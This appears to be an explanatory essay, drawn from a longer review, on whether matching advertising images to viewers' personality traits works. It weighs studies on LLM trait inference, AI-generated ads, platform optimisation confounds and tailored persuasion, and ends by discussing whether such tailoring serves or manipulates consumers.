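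Matz and her colleagues argue that the small effects still matter because marketers work at a large scale. In a passage quoted by Cambridge Judge Business School, they say that making a website or campaign slightly more appealing than a competitor's "might be the deciding factor" in a purchase. This is most plausible for customers who are almost indifferent between two brands. If ten million people saw an advertisement and 1% of them bought the product, a 2% increase in sales from better-matched pictures would add 2,000 sales, although hardly any viewers would have acted differently.

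The calculation works only if the 2% is real and applies to purchases. If a better match changes only what people say they will buy, sales won't rise, however large the audience. The company would also have to pay for the personality data, the matching and a wider choice of pictures.

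## Whether the results support automated tailoring of images

The 2019 study showed that a match between picture and viewer slightly improves a prediction. A working system would have to do more. It would choose a picture for each person without asking them anything, and the result would have to be better than showing everyone the most popular picture. The argument from the study to such a system rests on four premises:

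1. A company can learn viewers' traits without giving them a questionnaire.
2. It can find or make suitable pictures cheaply.
3. Matching works on real audiences as well as on paid participants.
4. Personality adds enough to justify its use.

### Learning traits without a questionnaire

Early attempts to infer personality from online data relied heavily on Facebook "likes". Language models can now infer it from ordinary writing, without training examples for the task. In 2024 Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's Big Five scores from their Facebook posts. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), the estimates correlated at 0.29 to 0.33 with self-reported scores, and openness and extraversion were the easiest traits to infer. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes this as comparable to traditional methods, but adds that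 accuracy varied between demographic groups. A company using such estimates would therefore tailor images better for some groups than for others.

Newer work with spoken language is less encouraging. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested three language models on interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the models' personality estimates with the interviewees' answers to a ten-item questionnaire. The best model reached a correlation of 0.25 for conscientiousness, and none exceeded 0.15 for any other trait. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not make them more accurate. GPT-4o Mini gave very similar scores when the researchers ran it three times on the same interviews, so a company could easily mistake its consistency for accuracy.

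The questionnaire was short, which adds noise, and the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Both could make the method look worse than it now is. But even an estimate that correlates 0.3 with the questionnaire would predict liking much less well than the questionnaire does. Suppose extraversion, measured by questionnaire, correlates 0.10 with liking for a picture of a party, and so explains 1% of the variance. If a company replaces the questionnaire with such an estimate, and the estimate's errors are unrelated to taste, the correlation with liking falls to 0.03. The estimate then explains 0.09% of the variance, which is 91% less than the questionnaire explained.

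The estimates are more useful for picking out extreme groups. At a correlation of 0.3, the tenth of people with the highest estimates would score, on average, about half a standard deviation above the mean on the questionnaire. A company could tailor pictures for them and show everyone else the general favourite, but the tailored pictures would then reach fewer people, and small effects are worthwhile when the audience is large.

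### Finding or making the pictures

The 2019 algorithm could only select from existing pictures, whereas image generators can make new ones. But an ordinary generator produces what the user describes, whether or not the image would help sell a product. In *Automated Alignment* (2024), Jansen, Heitmann and colleagues set out to train a generator directly on advertising goals, using an electric car, the Polestar 3, as their example.

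They started from 211,429 online advertisements and used an object detector to find those with cars. Removing other products and duplicates left 543. They erased the text from these, had consumers rate advertisements on goals such as attracting attention, and used the top-rated ones to train an open-source generator to produce successful car advertisements. They also trained it on separate pictures of the Polestar so that it could depict the product. In surveys, the generated advertisements could do better than the brand's own, and they beat pictures generated from only a description of the desired content.

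In the published version, *Picture perfect* (2026), Heitmann, Jansen and colleagues write a little more cautiously that the generated pictures "can match and even exceed" conventional advertising. They add that the generator can be adapted to specific audiences, which the University of Hamburg describes as quick and cheap.

This is close to what automated tailoring needs, but the researchers' "brand personality" differs from image personality. They trained the generator to make the car seem rugged or luxurious, whereas image personality depends on who likes the picture. To make pictures for people high in openness, a company could train the generator only on their ratings. Each additional group would need its own ratings, however, and cheaper pictures would not reduce the cost of collecting those ratings.

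A company could also generate thousands of pictures and use the 2019 algorithm to pick the best match, but this would partly select for the algorithm's mistakes. If its extraversion scores had a correlation of only 0.2 with the real extraversion of a picture's audience, a picture that scored three standard deviations above average would typically have an audience 0.6 standard deviations above average.

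Researchers can more easily test whether people click on generated pictures. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (*AI in disguise*, 2025) studied the advertising platform Taboola, which introduced a free image generator in July 2023. Advertisers often run several versions of an advertisement at once, so the researchers compared generated and human-made versions that the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign. The sample had 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers. Viewers clicked on 0.76% of the generated advertisements they saw and 0.65% of the human-made ones, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared versions within each campaign.

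They then had five online workers rate each picture from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI-generated). In their model, a generated picture rated 0 had about 33% higher odds of a click than a human-made picture with the same rating. The odds were equal at a rating of about 0.55, and at 1 the generated picture had about 21% lower odds. Generated pictures had an average rating of 0.49, close to the point of equal odds, which fits the lack of an overall difference. The researchers could not randomly assign how artificial a picture looked, so clumsy drawing, rather than suspicion of AI, may have put people off.

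Tailoring could make AI-generated pictures harder to pass off as human work. Raters tended to take faces as a sign of human work and strong colours as a sign of AI. In the 2019 study, people high in neuroticism were less attracted to pictures with faces. A picture generated for them would leave out faces, and so lose one feature that makes pictures look human-made.

In a 2026 presentation of the same project, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues said that pictures from newer generators still vary in how artificial they look. Other field tests favour generated pictures more clearly. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an Instagram campaign in which Daviet and Nishimura combined a generator with a system that learned from the results which pictures to try next. Their pictures averaged a click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with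 0.65% for a professional designer's. Eighteen months later the gap was much smaller, at 3.38% to 3.24%. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, fully generated advertisements drew 19% more clicks than human-made ones on Google's display network, but labelling them as AI-generated reduced clicks by 31%.

Cheap pictures of professional quality are therefore available. But none of these field results came from matching pictures to personality, and a click does not always lead to a sale. Exner and colleagues found no significant effect on the share of clicks that led to a conversion, such as a purchase.

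### Matching on real audiences

The participants in the 2019 study knew they were evaluating pictures. Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell had tested psychological targeting on people who were simply using Facebook, in field experiments published in 2017. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, summarise the result of those experiments as "substantial changes in behavior" when appeals fitted people's traits, but do not say how large the changes were.

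Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's own optimisation could explain the result. An advertising platform shows each advertisement to the people in the chosen audience it predicts are most likely to respond, rather than to a random sample, so different advertisements may reach different people.

Suppose an audience of extraverts contains frequent clickers, who click on 2% of all advertisements, and rare clickers, who click on 0.5%. The platform happens to show a lively advertisement to 60% frequent clickers and a quiet one to 40%. The click-through rates will be

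lively: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 1.4%

quiet: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 1.1%

The lively advertisement appears to work 27% better on extraverts, although nobody in the example cares which one they see.

Matz and co-authors responded to this objection in a 2018 reply titled "Facebook's optimization algorithms are highly unlikely to explain the effects of psychological targeting". The objection probably has limits, because a general bias towards one advertisement would not imitate matching. If the platform always found more responsive viewers for the lively advertisement, that advertisement would win among introverts too. To imitate matching, the platform would have to favour the lively advertisement among extraverts and the quiet one among introverts, which is possible because it optimises each campaign separately.

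Exner and colleagues faced the same difficulty on Taboola. They accepted that field data reflect the combined effect of an advertisement and the platform's targeting, and checked whether their results held in the first few days of a campaign, when the platform had little data on each advertisement. In the cleanest test of tailoring, researchers would randomly assign each person a picture and turn off the platform's optimisation.

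If the platform's optimisation produces the extra clicks, an advertiser can get them without knowing anyone's personality. The 2017 experiments also came before the image algorithm was published, so even if optimisation played no part, they would not show whether pictures chosen using the algorithm's 89 features work as well.

### What personality adds

The most direct later test with images is the PVP dataset, in which the Big Five barely improved predictions. Kim and colleagues found that information about viewers' psychology improved predictions for advice about managing money, where people's priorities differ, but hardly helped for safety advice that nearly everyone considers important.

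Matz and colleagues also reported some far higher correlations, including one of 0.95 between agreeableness and how persuasive people found pictures of bad consequences. If that described individual ratings, agreeableness would explain 90% of their variance, and the predictions could hardly be so poor. The figure probably describes averages over groups of people with the same agreeableness score, and averaging removes most of the other differences between people. It does not measure the gain from tailoring a picture to one person.

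One simple fact about behaviour, whether people already followed a piece of advice, was quite informative about how they rated its pictures. Those who followed the advice gave the pictures an average of 5.0 out of 10, while those who did not gave them 4.3.

Kim and colleagues then trained a language model to write descriptions of pictures for particular viewers, using the viewers' values instead of their Big Five scores. Its descriptions scored 4.77, compared with 4.45 for GPT-4o's. But the scores came from the researchers' own prediction model, which predicted human ratings poorly, and no viewers judged the new pictures. Both language models were also given the viewer's values, so the comparison does not show what the values contributed.

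There is more evidence on personality-tailored text. In four studies published in 2024, Matz and different co-authors used ChatGPT to write persuasive messages. As Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) recount in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, people found messages matched to their personality more persuasive, particularly for openness and extraversion, and in some cases would pay more for the product.

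Meguellati and colleagues showed 400 people the same picture of a phone with one of four one-line messages, each written by either GPT-3.5 or a person for readers high in either openness or neuroticism. After reading GPT-3.5's openness message, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for other people. This compares different people who read the same message, so people high in openness may just like new phones more. Matching did not help for neuroticism. People high in neuroticism averaged 3.77 and the others 4.15, a difference that could be due to chance.

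Xu and colleagues found that matching sometimes fails because the tailored versions differ in the strength of their arguments as well as their style. When GPT-4 wrote about a smartwatch for open-minded people, it called the watch "a timepiece of art" and neglected its practical functions, while its version for down-to-earth people covered health data, calls and payments. Matching worked for only one of the four combinations of product and trait. When the researchers required every version to mention the same features, matching effects appeared in nearly all their comparisons. The same problem can affect pictures. The most common error in the worst image descriptions by Kim and colleagues' model was failing to convey the message.

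Xu and colleagues also found that some styles suit a topic whoever the reader is. For a music festival, people generally preferred the message written for extraverts, by at least 0.65 standard deviations. Extraverts preferred it more strongly than introverts did, which is a matching effect. The largest matching effect in the study was 0.68 standard deviations. But even if the more and less extraverted halves of the sample differed by that much here, the less extraverted half would still prefer the extraverted message by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, so a company should show that message to everyone.

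Image-person fit can improve the prediction of liking without changing which picture a company should show. Suppose a beach picture has an average rating of 5.2 and a harbour picture 4.8, and fit shifts any one viewer's rating of either picture by at most 0.15. Fit can then narrow the 0.4 gap by at most 0.3, so the beach remains the better choice for every viewer. Tailoring helps only when the pictures are close in general appeal or tastes differ widely. Judging its value from the 2019 result would require knowing how much total liking rises when each person sees their predicted favourite instead of the overall favourite, which incremental predictive power does not measure.

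Better untailored advertisements are also a strong alternative to tailored ones. In a second study, Meguellati and colleagues compared complete advertisements built on general principles of persuasion, such as expert endorsement. Viewers preferred the AI-generated ones 59.1% of the time, and these were made without information about the viewers' personalities. The researchers also cite political experiments in which tailoring added little to a well-written general message.

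Results from tailored text do not show whether tailoring images works. Text can give a reason to buy that matters to one kind of person, which a change of colour or composition cannot do. But a picture can set a mood without making explicit claims that might put a reader off. Only an experiment that varies the picture and keeps the words fixed can show how much it helps to choose images by personality.

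Personality may be most useful when a company knows nothing about someone's taste in pictures. After a person has reacted to a few dozen pictures, a model can learn from those reactions directly. Using five trait scores is then a less direct way to predict the person's taste, particularly if the company had to estimate the scores from the person's online behaviour.

### Service or manipulation

In 2019 Matz compared tailoring to the work of a good shop assistant, who notices what kind of customer has come in and shows them things they are likely to enjoy. On this view, a well-matched picture saves people from irrelevant advertising, and someone who prefers a quiet beach loses nothing by seeing one in a holiday advertisement.

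Matz's later work on more ambitious uses includes research on using psychological fit to encourage saving, a 2023 article for managers on what psychological targeting can do and "How to Use it Right", and the book *Mindmasters* (2025), subtitled *The Data-Driven Science of Predicting and Changing Human Behavior*. Changing behaviour goes beyond showing customers what they already like, and whether it helps them depends on the change. Someone with the same knowledge of a person could help them save or sell them something they cannot afford.

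A critic would first point out that people know when they are talking to a salesperson, can guess what the salesperson has noticed, and can walk away. A viewer of a tailored picture usually doesn't know that other people saw a different one, or that a company inferred their personality from posts written for friends. In research by Tang and colleagues, described by Meguellati and colleagues, users often failed to notice personalised advertisements inside chatbots' answers. When the chatbot disclosed the advertisements, users trusted it less and found it more intrusive. If people object to a practice once they learn of it, their earlier failure to complain is weak evidence that they consented.

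The case against automated tailoring is strongest for neuroticism, because an advertiser who knows that someone is anxious can try either to calm or to frighten them. Matz and her co-authors linked neuroticism to a taste for calm pictures, and showing people those seems harmless, but an algorithm trained to maximise sales would choose frightening pictures if those sold more. A shop assistant who frightened customers to sell more would no longer count as helpful.

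Defenders can reply that the effects are too small to override anyone's judgement, which is probably true for a single picture. But the commercial argument is that small effects become valuable across millions of people. If slight pushes towards a purchase add up to real profit, they also add up to purchases that people regret.
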